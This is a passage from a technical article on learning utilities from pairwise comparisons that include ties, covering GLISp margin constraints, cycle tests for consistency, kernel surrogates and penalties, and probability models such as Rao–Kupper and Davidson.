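All four differences equal 1, which is large enough for a preference and small enough for a tie. Items b and d have the same utility, yet the judge prefers a to b and ties a with d. The four comparisons form one of the two patterns that a semiorder forbids. In the other, the judge prefers x to y and y to z but ties w with both x and z. Utilities of 2 for x, 1 for y and w, and 0 for z satisfy the constraints for this pattern, again without slack.

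Under Luce's model, a preference requires a difference strictly greater than the threshold, so no difference can count as both a preference and a tie. GLISp and the prediction rule of Previtali and colleagues allow equality in both conditions, so a difference of exactly σ satisfies both. Such differences are common in practice because the penalty on weights shrinks every difference as far as the constraints allow, which leaves many at exactly σ, including the one between A and B on the dial.

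The natural fix is to give ties their own limit. Preferences still require a lead of σ, but a tie now requires |u(x) − u(y)| ≤ δ + ε, where δ < σ. In the example with a, b, c and d, the preferences add up to a difference of at least 2σ and the ties to at most 2δ, so the total slack is at least 2(σ − δ). With δ = σ/2, the contradiction produces a total slack of at least σ. Using the slack to detect contradictions, for example to test whether a judge fits the semiorder model, is therefore reliable only when the two limits differ.

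The narrower band also gives ties more influence. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.25, the dial utilities become 0.58, −0.42 and −0.17, and A's lead over C rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

### Testing consistency with cycles

An engineer can check whether a set of answers is consistent without fitting a surrogate. Every constraint without slack limits how far one utility can exceed another, and computer scientists call such a collection a system of difference constraints. To test it, draw a point for each option and an arrow for each limit, where an arrow from x to y with length w means u(y) ≤ u(x) + w:

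- A preference for x over y gives an arrow from x to y with length −σ.
- A tie between x and y gives an arrow in each direction, both with length δ.

Utility returns to its starting value around any closed loop of arrows, so the lengths of the arrows cannot have a negative sum if the constraints hold. A loop with a negative sum is called a bad cycle, and it proves that no utility function satisfies the constraints. A loop with k preferences and m ties has a total length of mδ − kσ, so it is a bad cycle when kσ > mδ.

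Conversely, if there is no bad cycle, some utility fits. Let u(x) be the length of the shortest route that ends at x, where a route with no arrows has length 0. If an arrow of length w leads from x to y, adding it to the shortest route to x gives a route to y, so u(y) ≤ u(x) + w, as required. On the dial with σ = 1 and δ = 0.5, this gives utilities of 0, −1 and −0.5. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for shortest routes, either finds these lengths or detects a bad cycle.

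The driver who prefers A to B and B to C but ties A with C produces a loop with two preferences and one tie. Its total is δ − 2σ, which is negative whenever the band δ is no wider than the margin σ. Each pattern that a semiorder forbids has two preferences and two ties, so its total is 2δ − 2σ, which is zero when δ = σ and negative when δ < σ.

The test also helps explain slack in a fitted model. If there is no bad cycle but the fit still uses slack, the judge's answers are not the cause. The surrogate may be too inflexible to produce the required utilities, or λ may be so large that violating a constraint adds less to the objective than increasing the weights would.

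When there is a bad cycle, the engineer has to decide which answers to doubt. Greco, Mousseau and Slowinski (2005), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, give each comparison a switch that turns its constraint off, and use a solver to find the smallest set of constraints to turn off so that the rest are consistent. They then rule out that set and search again, which produces a list of alternative corrections. The judge chooses from this list, whereas with slack the penalties determine the choice automatically. In the example with A, B and C, withdrawing any one of the three answers is enough.

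### The cost of a narrower band

Making the band narrower than the margin has a price, because it can reject answers from a perfectly consistent judge. Luce's coffee drinker, whose utility falls by 0.01 from each cup to the next and who notices differences above 0.5, would give these five answers:

- The drinker prefers cup 0 to cup 51 and cup 51 to cup 102.
- The drinker ties cup 0 with cup 34, cup 34 with cup 68, and cup 68 with cup 102.

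The preferences require the utility of cup 0 to exceed that of cup 102 by at least 2σ, but the ties allow a difference of at most 3δ, which is 1.5σ when δ = σ/2. The answers therefore form a bad cycle, even though a simple utility with a fixed threshold produced them.

If the drinker compared every pair of cups, δ would have to be at least 50/51 of σ. This bound comes from a loop that goes from cup 0 to cup 51 by a preference, back to cup 1 by a tie, on to cup 52 by a preference, and so on. After 50 such pairs of steps, the loop is at cup 50, and one more tie leads back to cup 0. The loop contains 50 preferences and 51 ties, so the constraints require 50σ ≤ 51δ. The drinker's true utilities satisfy the constraints at exactly this ratio, because the smallest difference the drinker notices is 0.51 and the largest that goes unnoticed is 0.50.

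With a finite number of options, some δ below σ always fits a judge who follows Luce's model. But when δ is nearly equal to σ, a real contradiction requires only 2(σ − δ) of slack, which is easy to miss. A much smaller δ makes contradictions obvious but also penalises genuine chains of small differences. A difference between δ and σ also counts as neither a tie nor a preference, so the engineer has to choose a cut-off for predictions.

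The ratio δ/σ is therefore an assumption about the judge, unlike the size of σ under squared slack. When the driver runs a short series of laps and rarely compares chains of similar settings, a δ of about half of σ is a reasonable starting point. When there are many closely spaced options, δ should be close to σ, and the cycle test is then better than slack for finding contradictions.

### Earlier methods and their treatment of ties

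Decision analysts used constraints like these decades before GLISp. Jacquet-Lagreze and Siskos (1982), in *Assessing a set of additive utility functions for multicriteria decision-making*, introduced UTA, a method for options scored on several criteria, such as job candidates rated on experience and personal qualities. The decision-maker ranks a few familiar options, and a linear programme finds a utility that reproduces the ranking. The utility is a sum of one function per criterion, and none of these functions may fall as the score rises.

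In UTA, as Greco and colleagues describe it, a preferred option's utility must exceed the other's by at least a small positive amount, and tied options must have exactly equal utilities, which corresponds to δ = 0. The programme assigns errors to options instead of comparisons. It may raise or lower each option's utility, and it minimises the total adjustment. Exact equality suits a ranking, where options that share a place are supposed to be interchangeable. It would fail for the coffee drinker, whose ties are not transitive.

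Because a linear programme can have many solutions, Greco and colleagues calculate the smallest and largest values of u(x) − u(y) over all utilities that fit the answers, instead of choosing one utility. If the smallest value is at least zero, every such utility ranks x at least as high as y. On the dial, the arrows from A to B and from B to C mean that A must lead C by at least σ − δ. With GLISp's shared threshold this lower limit is zero, so the answers guarantee only that A is no worse than C.

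Machine-learning researchers arrived at margins through support vector machines, classifiers that separate two groups of points with as wide a gap as possible. *Analogy-Based Preference Learning with Kernels*, by Ahmadi Fahandar and Hüllermeier (2019), explains the link for a utility that is a weighted sum of an option's features. If the judge prefers x to y, the weighted sum of the feature differences x − y must be positive. Each preference thus gives a classifier x − y as an example of the positive class and y − x as an example of the negative class, while a tie belongs to neither class.

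Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer (1999), in *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression*, used this idea to learn from options that people had sorted into ranks. For every pair with different ranks, they required the higher-ranked option to lead by at least 1 − ε, where ε is the pair's slack. They minimised the squared length of the weight vector plus C times the total slack. C plays the same role as 2/(λσ) in GLISp when all the slack penalty weights are 1, so they could fix the margin at 1 without loss of generality. They also proved that, for a utility that orders every training pair correctly, a larger margin gives a tighter upper bound on the expected number of wrongly ordered pairs.

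Herbrich and colleagues left pairs of equal rank out of the training set. After training, they placed a boundary on the utility scale between each pair of neighbouring ranks, halfway between the closest options on either side. The model gives the same rank to all options between two adjacent boundaries. Its ties are therefore transitive, unlike those of an indifference band, but two options with almost the same utility get different ranks if a boundary lies between them. In a test on ranked medical documents, the method ordered pairs better than a classifier that treated each rank as a separate class. The test excluded pairs of equal rank, so it did not measure how well the method predicts ties.

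Chapelle and Keerthi (2009) credit the ranking support vector machine to Herbrich and colleagues and to Thorsten Joachims, who used it in 2002 to improve search engines. Joachims took his comparisons from clicks. If a user skipped the second link on a results page and clicked the third, the third counted as better. Two clicked links gave no comparison, so these data contained no ties either. Chapelle and Keerthi found that earlier evaluations had underrated the method because the software had stopped training too soon, and that their training methods were about 100,000 times faster.

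Market researchers brought support-vector constraints into conjoint analysis, which estimates how much buyers value each feature of a product from their choices between product descriptions. A buyer who has to pick one product gives a preference even when two seem equally attractive, so the data again contain no ties. Unlike these support-vector methods, GLISp accepts ties as answers, although many of them have no effect on the fit.

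### Graded answers

Margins can also represent how strongly the judge prefers an option. Bemporad and Piga suggest adding the answers "much better" and "much worse", and requiring a lead much larger than σ for each. If "much better" has a margin of 3σ, the constraint is u(x) − u(y) ≥ 3σ − ε. The problem remains a linear or quadratic programme, and the cycle test still works, with an arrow of length −3σ for this constraint.

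An answer of "much better" can contradict a driver's other answers where "better" would not. Suppose δ = σ and a driver ties A with C and C with B. The utilities of A and B can then differ by at most 2σ, which is compatible with the answer that A is better than B, but not that A is much better.

The factor of 3 is the analyst's assumption, however, and the comparisons alone cannot confirm it. The constraints also set only a minimum difference in utility, so a pair that the driver calls "better" may end up further apart than a pair that the driver calls "much better". Adding the condition u(x) − u(y) ≤ 3σ + ε for "better" answers prevents this, but then those answers also rely on an assumption about the size of the difference.

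Greco and colleagues avoid choosing a number by asking the judge to compare two differences. If the judge says that the improvement from b to a is at least as large as the improvement from d to c, the constraint is u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d). This is still linear, so a solver can handle it, but it involves up to four options and the cycle test no longer applies. The comparison is also harder for the judge, who has to keep two pairs in mind at once. A driver comparing suspension settings could need up to four laps to give one answer, while a graded comparison takes only two.

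## Kernel surrogates

The simplified programmes above gave each setting its own weight, so a comparison between A and B provided no information about position 0.9. GLISp's full surrogate multiplies each weight by a bump-shaped function that spreads over the neighbouring settings. The constraints stay the same, but each one now involves all the weights. Solving for the weights gives a utility for every position on the dial.

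### A weighted sum of bumps

Bemporad and Piga write the surrogate as

u(x) = β₁φ(γr₁) + … + β_Nφ(γr_N),

where rᵢ is the distance from x to the i-th option tried. The radial function φ gives the shape of the bump, and the shape parameter γ > 0 sets its width, with a larger γ giving a narrower bump. Once φ and γ are fixed, every φ(γrᵢ) is a known number, so the constraints are still linear in the weights.

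Previtali and colleagues list six common radial functions, shown here with t = γr:

| Radial function | φ(t) | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | exp(−t²) | 1 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Inverse quadratic | 1/(1 + t²) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Inverse multiquadric | 1/√(1 + t²) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Multiquadric | √(1 + t²) | 1 | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Linear | t | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Thin plate spline | t² log t | 0 | 0 | 2.77 |

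The first three functions peak at their centre and fade with distance, so a positive weight raises the utility around a setting and a negative weight lowers it. The last three eventually grow with distance, but a sum of them can still fit the answers because the weights can have either sign. The linear function has a sharp point at its centre, so a surrogate built from it can have a kink at every setting tried. The other five give smooth surrogates.

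Bemporad and Piga used the inverse quadratic in their tests. The kernel from the dial example, k(d) = exp(−d²/2), is the Gaussian with γ = 1/√2.

### Two penalties on the weights

GLISp's penalty on the weights is their plain sum of squares. Support vector machines instead penalise the kernel norm (strictly, its square),

β′Kβ = the sum of βᵢβⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all i and j,

where K is the table of similarities between the options tried. The most probable utility under a Gaussian-process prior minimises the same quantity plus a loss for the answers.

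The dial shows how much the choice matters. With the kernel above, the similarity is 0.607 between neighbouring settings and 0.135 between A and C, so the utilities are

- u(A) = β_A + 0.607β_B + 0.135β_C,
- u(B) = 0.607β_A + β_B + 0.607β_C,
- u(C) = 0.135β_A + 0.607β_B + β_C.

Let σ = 1 and let λ be small enough that the fit uses no slack. As in the simplified programme, A then leads B by exactly the margin, so

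0.393β_A − 0.393β_B − 0.471β_C = 1.

It is easiest to ignore the tie between B and C at first and check it at the end.

The weights that minimize the sum of squares are the point closest to the origin among those that satisfy the equation. That point is proportional to the equation's coefficients, (0.393, −0.393, −0.471). Dividing these by the sum of their squares, 0.532, gives weights of 0.74, −0.74 and −0.89.

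For the kernel norm, setting the derivative to zero makes the utilities, rather than the weights, proportional to the same coefficients. Weights of 1, −1 and 0 produce utilities of 0.393, −0.393 and −0.471. The first utility exceeds the second by 0.787, so dividing the weights by 0.787 raises this difference to 1 and gives weights of 1.27, −1.27 and 0.

| | Kernel norm | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
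| Weights of A, B, C | 1.27, −1.27, 0 | 0.74, −0.74, −0.89 |
| Utilities of A, B, C | 0.50, −0.50, −0.60 | 0.17, −0.83, −1.23 |
| β′Kβ | 1.27 | 1.83 |
| Sum of squared weights | 3.23 | 1.88 |

B and C differ by 0.10 under the kernel norm and by 0.41 under the sum of squares. Both differences are below 1, so the tie constraint is inactive and ignoring it did not change the results. A leads B under both surrogates, but their results for C differ.

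The disagreement comes from C's bump. Because B is closer to C, a negative weight on C lowers B more than it lowers A, which helps produce A's required lead over B. One unit of weight on C changes the lead by 0.47, compared with 0.39 for a unit on A or B. The sum of squares penalizes all three weights equally, so minimizing it gives C the largest weight in magnitude.

As a result, the sum-of-squares surrogate can widen the gap between two options just after the driver has called them equivalent. Before the driver tries C, only A and B have bumps, and both penalties give weights of 1.27 and −1.27 and predict a utility of −0.60 at position 2. The driver then tries C and finds it equivalent to B. The kernel-norm surrogate doesn't change, but the sum-of-squares surrogate lowers C to −1.23 and makes the gap between B and C four times as wide. The gap widens because trying C adds a bump that the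 programme can use. The tie itself has no effect.

The kernel norm is therefore the safer penalty for predicting comparisons. The flaw matters less when the goal is to find the best setting, because the driver's next comparisons can correct the surrogate near the optimum.

### The representer theorem

The kernel norm also explains why the bumps should be centred only on the options tried, which the weighted sum alone does not. *Kernel methods in machine learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) starts from a much larger space, which contains weighted sums of bumps centred anywhere and the limits of such sums. Each function u in this space has a norm ‖u‖, and for a finite sum of bumps ‖u‖² is β′Kβ.

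The representer theorem concerns any objective of the form

loss(u(x₁), …, u(x_N)) + Ω(‖u‖²),

where Ω is strictly increasing. It states that every minimiser is a weighted sum of the N bumps centred on x₁, …, x_N. The loss can be any function of the N utilities and may be infinite, so the theorem covers hinge losses as well as strict constraints.

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) outlines the proof, which splits u into a weighted sum of the N bumps and a remainder at right angles to all of them. The value u(xᵢ) equals the inner product of u with the bump at xᵢ, so the remainder does not affect the utilities of the options tried. By Pythagoras' theorem, a nonzero remainder increases ‖u‖², so removing it reduces the penalty without changing the loss. A minimiser therefore has no remainder, and the search over infinitely many functions reduces to finding the N weights.

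For comparisons, the same argument gives a stronger result. The loss depends only on differences such as u(A) − u(B), so the minimiser is a weighted sum with one term for each comparison, the difference between the two options' bumps. The weights on the individual bumps therefore add up to zero, as 1.27, −1.27 and 0 do. An option whose comparisons all have inactive constraints gets no weight, which is why trying C changed nothing. GLISp's penalty lacks this property because it measures the size of the weights, not of the function they produce.

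Hofmann and colleagues show that, when a kernel depends only on x − y, the squared norm ‖u‖² adds up the frequency components of u, giving more weight to frequencies that are weak in the kernel. A Gaussian kernel contains very little of the high frequencies, so rapid wiggles in u make the norm large. If the utilities of two settings differ by σ = 1, ‖u‖² must be at least 1/(2 − 2k(d)), where d is the distance between the settings. This bound is 1.27 for settings one position apart and about 100 for settings a tenth of a position apart. When a driver reports a preference between two nearly identical settings, the programme's solution may therefore use slack instead of fully separating them, even if the answer is consistent with all the others.

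### Radial functions without a norm

β′Kβ can serve as a squared length only if it is never negative. Mathematicians call a kernel positive definite when this holds for every set of options and weights. The Gaussian, inverse quadratic and inverse multiquadric functions pass this test, but the thin plate spline fails it.

On the dial with γ = 1, the thin plate spline is 0 at distances 0 and 1, and 2.77 at distance 2. Weights of 1, 0 and −1 on A, B and C give β′Kβ = −5.5, and doubling the weights gives −22. A programme that minimised β′Kβ could lower its objective without limit by increasing the weights.

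Some functions define a norm only if the weights meet extra conditions. Hofmann and colleagues describe conditionally positive definite kernels, for which β′Kβ must be non-negative only when the weights add up to zero. The linear and multiquadric functions belong to this class once their signs are reversed. They suit comparisons well because the weights already add up to zero with comparison data, and adding a constant to all utilities then changes neither the norm nor the comparisons.

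The thin plate spline needs a second condition, that the weights multiplied by the positions also add up to zero. The weights 1, 0 and −1 violate it, but 1, −2 and 1 satisfy both conditions and give β′Kβ = 5.5. The surrogate then needs a separate, unpenalized straight-line term. GLISp needs neither the conditions nor the extra term because it penalizes the sum of squared weights, which is non-negative whatever the radial function.

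Papers differ on whether the distance d in the kernel formula is squared. Bemporad and Piga call d the Euclidean distance but define it as the squared distance. Cercola and colleagues also use the squared distance, while Previtali and colleagues use the unsquared distance. With the squared distance, the Gaussian becomes exp(−γ²r⁴), where r is the Euclidean distance, and this function is not positive definite. This is harmless under GLISp's penalty, but a method based on the kernel norm could get a negative penalty if it used the same formula.

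### The width decides the missing answer

The surrogate has to predict how the driver would compare A with C. With the kernel exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)) and the kernel norm, the utilities of A and B are 0.5 and −0.5 at every lengthscale ℓ, but C's utility depends on ℓ. It is u(C) = −κ(1 + κ + κ²)/2, where κ is the kernel similarity between neighbouring settings.

| Lengthscale ℓ | u(C) | A's lead over C | Prediction with σ = 1 |
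|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.08 | 0.58 | tie |
| 1 | −0.60 | 1.10 | A better |
| 2 | −1.17 | 1.67 | A better |
| 5 | −1.44 | 1.94 | A better |

With narrow bumps, C's utility is nearly independent of A's and B's, so it stays close to zero. With wide bumps, the surrogate approaches a straight line that falls by 1 per position and would reach −1.5 at C. The gap between B and C never exceeds 1, so the tie is inactive at every lengthscale and does not help in choosing one.

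Bemporad and Piga choose the width by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each candidate value of γ, they set aside each comparison in turn, fit the surrogate to the others, and check whether it predicts the answer they set aside. They keep the γ with the most correct predictions. In their tests, they tried ten values, from 0.1 to about 6.3 times the starting value. They recalibrated at only a few points during each run, but recalibration still took 40% to 80% of the computing time.

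The test suits GLISp because the driver compares each new setting only with the best so far, which leaves a single chain of comparisons between any two settings. Removing one comparison splits the settings into two groups with no answers linking them, so the surrogate can predict the missing answer only from the overlap between bumps.

The procedure has two weaknesses, however. Bemporad and Piga never set aside comparisons that involve the current best setting, because those matter most for the fit, so if one setting has beaten all the others, no comparisons are left to test. Their scoring rule also counts a tie as correctly predicted only if the two fitted utilities are exactly equal, which almost never happens. Ties therefore count as errors at nearly every width and don't affect which width is chosen. The prediction rule of Previtali and colleagues fixes the second problem by counting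 any difference below σ as a tie.

Neither rule helps choose a lengthscale for the dial. When the preference for A is held out, the fitted utilities are all zero and wrongly predict a tie. When the tie is held out, the kernel-norm surrogate predicts it correctly under the σ rule. Every lengthscale therefore scores one out of two. With so few answers, the engineer has to choose the lengthscale from knowledge of the suspension.

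Using a single width also assumes that distances are comparable across parameters. Bemporad and Piga rescale each parameter to run from −1 to 1 before fitting. Benavoli and Azzimonti use a kernel with a separate lengthscale for each parameter. The fitted utility can then be more sensitive to front damping than to rear damping, for example, but there are more lengthscales to estimate from the data.

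### Predictions far from the data

Bemporad and Piga warn against using the surrogate to predict comparisons between arbitrary new options, because the procedure is designed to find the optimum, not to approximate the function everywhere, and because the chosen radial functions may be unable to reproduce the function's shape. In a test problem with two parameters and 25 options, their surrogate guided the search to the optimum even though its shape was quite different from the true function's.

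The dial shows a third problem, which affects any radial function that fades with distance. Under the kernel norm with ℓ = 1, the surrogate falls from 0.50 at A to about −0.71 near position 1.5, then rises to −0.16 at position 3 and almost 0 at position 5. It therefore ranks position 5 above B and C, although the driver gave no reason to expect this. The surrogate rises only because the radial functions fade to zero, which is higher than the utilities of B and C.

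A single fitted function doesn't show where this happens. An engineer can check how far a setting is from the nearest one tried, or use a method that also estimates the uncertainty of each utility.

### Kernels on pairs

A kernel can also measure how similar two comparisons are. Let q(x, y) be the strength of the preference for x over y, with positive values when x is better. If q(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), then a kernel k on options implies the preference kernel on pairs,

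k_pref((x, y), (x′, y′)) = k(x, x′) + k(y, y′) − k(x, y′) − k(y, x′).

This reproduces the kernel-norm result for the dial without any utilities. The pair (A, B) has a similarity of 0.787 to itself, 0.078 to (B, C), and 0.865 to (A, C). Since A leads B by 1, the predicted lead for each pair is its similarity to (A, B) divided by 0.787. B is therefore predicted to lead C by 0.10, and A to lead C by 1.10.

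The third lead is exactly the sum of the other two. Benavoli and Azzimonti show that this holds for any three options, so the preference kernel has transitivity built in. They tested the kernel on a simulated judge of temperature and humidity, using 130 comparisons for training and 60 for testing. It predicted 95% of the test answers correctly, compared with 86% for an ordinary Gaussian-process classifier and 85% for a small neural network, although both of those were also trained on every pair in reverse order. When two training answers implied a third by transitivity, the preference kernel always predicted it, while the other two models did so 94% of the time. The test favoured the preference kernel, however, because the simulated judge had a utility function, as that kernel assumes.

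Other kernels on pairs encode different assumptions. Ahmadi Fahandar and Hüllermeier proposed an analogy kernel, based on the idea that if a relates to b as c relates to d, a preference for a over b suggests a preference for c over d. With each feature scaled to run from 0 to 1, the similarity for one feature is

1 − |(a − b) − (c − d)|

if the two differences have the same sign, and 0 otherwise. The kernel averages this over the features. On the dial, the step from A to B is identical to the step from B to C, so the similarity is 1 and the driver's preference for A over B suggests an equally strong preference for B over C. The driver's tie contradicts this. The analogy kernel suits judges who like more of a feature wherever they start, and it fails for judges whose taste levels off or has a peak.

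### Giving up a single utility

Some judges have preferences that run in a circle, and then no utility fits. A kernel for such judges only has to guarantee that q(x, y) = −q(y, x):

k_E((x, y), (x′, y′)) = k(x, x′)k(y, y′) − k(x, y′)k(y, x′).

On the dial, the same preference for A over B now gives B a lead of 0.37 over C and A a lead of 0.83 over C. No utility function could produce these leads, because A's lead of 1 over B and B's lead over C add up to 1.37, not 0.83. With σ = 1, this kernel predicts that the driver will find A and C equivalent, whereas the preference kernel predicts that the driver will prefer A.

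*A kernel-based framework for learning graded relations from data* (2011) uses kernels of this type for intransitive relations and shows that a simpler version can represent only rankings. *Efficient Regularized Least-Squares Algorithms for Conditional Ranking on Relational Data* (2012) adds that the kernel can approximate any continuous relation in which swapping the options reverses the result. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (Chau, González and Sejdinovic, 2020) extends such a guarantee to unbounded sets of options, provided the kernel on options is flexible enough.

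Because of this flexibility, the slack may not reveal contradictions in the driver's answers. If the driver preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, any utility would need a total slack of at least 3σ, but the intransitive kernel can fit all three answers with none. There may also be no best setting, because each of the three loses to another.

Chau and colleagues found that their model predicted preferences better than a utility-based model on every real dataset they tried, and they conclude that inconsistent preferences are common. One possible cause is that a judge applies different criteria to different pairs because a feature of one option changes the criterion. Another is that options form groups, with a clear ranking inside each group but no meaningful comparison between groups. Their model doesn't allow ties, so we can't tell from it how a judge who could call two options equivalent would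 treat such pairs.

Benavoli and Azzimonti argue against dropping transitivity by default. They consider it more informative and more accurate to model the reasons for inconsistency, such as noise, a threshold or conflicting utilities. Better prediction by the intransitive kernel does not show that any one person's preferences are intransitive, since comparisons pooled from several people can form a cycle even if each person is consistent. For a single driver and a few dozen laps, a utility is the better starting assumption, because transitivity lets the engineer infer many answers without asking the driver. The intransitive kernel becomes useful when there are many answers and the cycles persist after the engineer repeats the questions.

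### Adding sensor measurements

A surrogate built only from comparisons ignores anything else the engineer knows about the car. Cercola and colleagues extended GLISp to use sensor measurements, such as vertical acceleration and pitch rate. The engineer first writes a hypothesis function,

h(x) = w₁J₁(x) + … + w_pJ_p(x),

where each J is a quantity computed from sensors or a simulation and each w is an unknown weight. The programme then adds the penalty

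λ_LS × the sum of (u(xᵢ) − h(xᵢ))² over the settings tried,

and finds the weights of the bumps and of the measurements together. The problem remains a quadratic programme because h is linear in its weights. If a measurement has nothing to do with the driver's preferences, its fitted weight should shrink.

With λ_LS = 0, the method is ordinary GLISp. A very large value can override the driver's preferences, since the optimal solution may include slack on a preference in order to stay close to the hypothesis. Cercola and colleagues therefore choose λ_LS by cross-validation, together with the bump width and the penalty on the bump weights.

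The test of the method used an artificial function of seven variables, with new random coefficients in each of 10 runs. The error was the difference between the best value found and the true optimum. After 8 iterations, the mean error was about 0.45 with the hypothesis and 2.82 without it. At the last iteration, the means were 0.28 and 1.90, respectively, and the standard deviation of the errors was about 2.5 times as large without the hypothesis.

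These numbers come from a very favourable case, because the hypothesis had the same form as the true function, a weighted sum of five known terms. The algorithm therefore had to learn only five coefficients, whereas ordinary GLISp had to learn an unknown function of seven variables. In the simulated suspension test with two damping settings, the hypothesis again had the right form, and the answers contained no noise. The gain would probably be smaller for an engineer whose formula is less accurate.

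The penalty also applies only at settings the driver has tried. Elsewhere the hypothesis acts through the bumps, so a surrogate made of fading bumps still returns to zero far from the data. The utility could instead be h(x) plus a weighted sum of bumps, so that the bumps only correct the hypothesis. Far from the data, the prediction would then return to the sensor formula, which is an improvement only if the formula holds there.

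## Probability models with a tie outcome

In GLISp, a fitted utility either satisfies an answer or violates it by some amount. A probability model instead gives the probability of each possible answer for every utility difference d = u(x) − u(y). The analyst then chooses the utilities that make the judge's actual answers most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. With such a model, the analyst can predict how often a driver would answer "equivalent" if the engineer repeated a question, and can estimate the indifference band from the answers.

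### Two possible answers

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the first of these models in 1927. In its simplest form, the judge perceives each option's utility plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation s, and prefers whichever option seems better. If the two errors are independent, their difference has standard deviation √2 s, so the probability that the judge prefers x is

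Φ(d/(√2 s)).

The Bradley–Terry model (1952) replaces the normal curve with the logistic function L(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), so the judge prefers x with probability L(d). If we define an option's strength as π = e^u, this probability equals π_x/(π_x + π_y). The difference d is therefore the logarithm of the odds. At d = 2 the odds are 7.4 to 1, and the judge prefers x 88% of the time. The Elo formula for chess ratings is the same function on another scale, where d = 1 corresponds to about 174 rating points.

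The two curves are similar except at large differences, where the logistic model gives the weaker option a better chance. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that analysts usually prefer the logistic model because its heavier tails fit real data better and its calculations are easier. Neither model allows ties.

### A threshold with noise

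The most direct way to allow ties is to combine Thurstone's noise with Luce's threshold, as W. A. Glenn and H. A. David did in 1960. The judge reports a preference only if the perceived difference exceeds δ:

- The judge prefers x with probability Φ((d − δ)/(√2 s)).
- The judge prefers y with probability Φ((−d − δ)/(√2 s)).
- The judge ties them with the remaining probability.

Suppose √2 s equals δ. The driver reports a tie between two equally good settings 68% of the time. If one setting is better by 1.5δ, the driver prefers it 69% of the time, reports a tie 30% and prefers the worse setting about 1%.

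Only the ratios d/s and δ/s affect these probabilities, so doubling the utilities, the threshold and the noise together leaves them unchanged. Erarslan and colleagues therefore fix s when they estimate δ. On all seven test functions, their search for the best option worked about equally well when they varied s from a quarter to four times its usual value.

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) fits the threshold model to the answers of 303 students in Vienna, who compared six universities in pairs and said which they would prefer for a semester abroad, or that they had no preference. With √2 s = 1, London's utility was 0.998, Paris's was 0.566 and the threshold was 0.153. Between London and Paris, the model predicts that 61% of students prefer London, 28% prefer Paris and 11% have no preference. The actual shares were 61%, 30% and 9%.

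### Rao–Kupper and Davidson

Rao and Kupper added the same threshold to the Bradley–Terry model in 1967. The judge prefers x with probability

L(d − δ) = π_x/(π_x + νπ_y), where ν = e^δ,

and prefers y with probability L(−d − δ). The probability of a tie is

(ν² − 1) × L(d − δ) × L(−d − δ).

The parameter ν ≥ 1 is the factor by which x must be stronger than y for the judge to choose x half the time. Two equally strong options tie with probability (ν − 1)/(ν + 1).

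Davidson started from a different principle in 1970. Luce had proposed, in his choice axiom, that the odds between two options should not depend on what other answers are available. Davidson therefore kept the odds of x against y at π_x/π_y, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two preference probabilities. The three probabilities are

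- π_x/(π_x + π_y + ν√(π_xπ_y)) for x,
- π_y/(π_x + π_y + ν√(π_xπ_y)) for y,
- ν√(π_xπ_y)/(π_x + π_y + ν√(π_xπ_y)) for a tie.

Davidson's ν can be any non-negative number. When two options are equal, ν is the ratio of ties to wins by each option, so they tie with probability ν/(2 + ν). Some papers define ν differently. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) writes 2ν where Davidson has ν, so its setting of ν = 1 makes equal options tie half the time, compared with a third of the time under Davidson's definition. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* extends the model to comparisons of more than two options.

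The table compares the models when equal options tie a third of the time, which requires ν = 2 for Rao–Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson. Each cell gives the probabilities of a preference for x, a tie and a preference for y.

| d | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.58, 0.27, 0.16 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.79, 0.15, 0.06 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |

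Part of the gap between the columns arises because d is on a different scale in each model. At d = 2, the odds of preferring x to preferring y are 7.4 to 1 under Davidson but 12.4 to 1 under Rao–Kupper. Davidson's model reaches 12.4 to 1 at d = 2.52, where the probabilities of preferring x, a tie, and preferring y are 0.73, 0.21 and 0.06. It still predicts more ties than Rao–Kupper at the same odds, 21% against 15%.

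The models also differ in how often they predict a tie rather than a preference for the worse option. Under Davidson, ties are more frequent than preferences for the worse option by a factor of νe^(d/2), which grows without limit as d increases. Under Rao–Kupper, this factor never exceeds ν² − 1, which is 3 in the table. Comparisons between very unequal options are therefore the best data for choosing between the two models. The factor also grows without limit in a threshold model with normal noise, so the limit in Rao–Kupper comes from the logistic curve, not the threshold.

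Davidson's model also has a two-step interpretation. The judge first decides whether to declare any difference, with odds of 2cosh(d/2)/ν, and then picks a winner by the Bradley–Terry rule. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) uses a similar structure for a language model that describes how two texts differ. If the language model doesn't mention a feature, such as work experience in a cover letter, the omission counts as evidence that the texts are similar in that respect. The first step uses cosh(d) instead of cosh(d/2), so as d grows, omissions become rare faster than ties do in Davidson's model.

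### Recording a tie as half a win

Many analysts keep the two-outcome model and split each tie between the options. Some give each option one win and one loss, and others give each option half a win and half a loss. Ameli and colleagues note that earlier work on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, used the second method.

To see what this does, consider how the logarithm of an answer's probability changes with d. The derivative measures how strongly the answer pulls d up or down during fitting. For a Rao–Kupper tie, it is

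L(δ − d) − L(δ + d),

which is negative when d is positive and positive when d is negative, so the tie always pulls d towards zero. As δ approaches zero, the derivative becomes 1 − 2L(d). Recording one win and one loss in the Bradley–Terry model adds log L(d) + log L(−d) to the log-likelihood, and the derivative of this sum is also 1 − 2L(d). Half a win and half a loss gives half as much.

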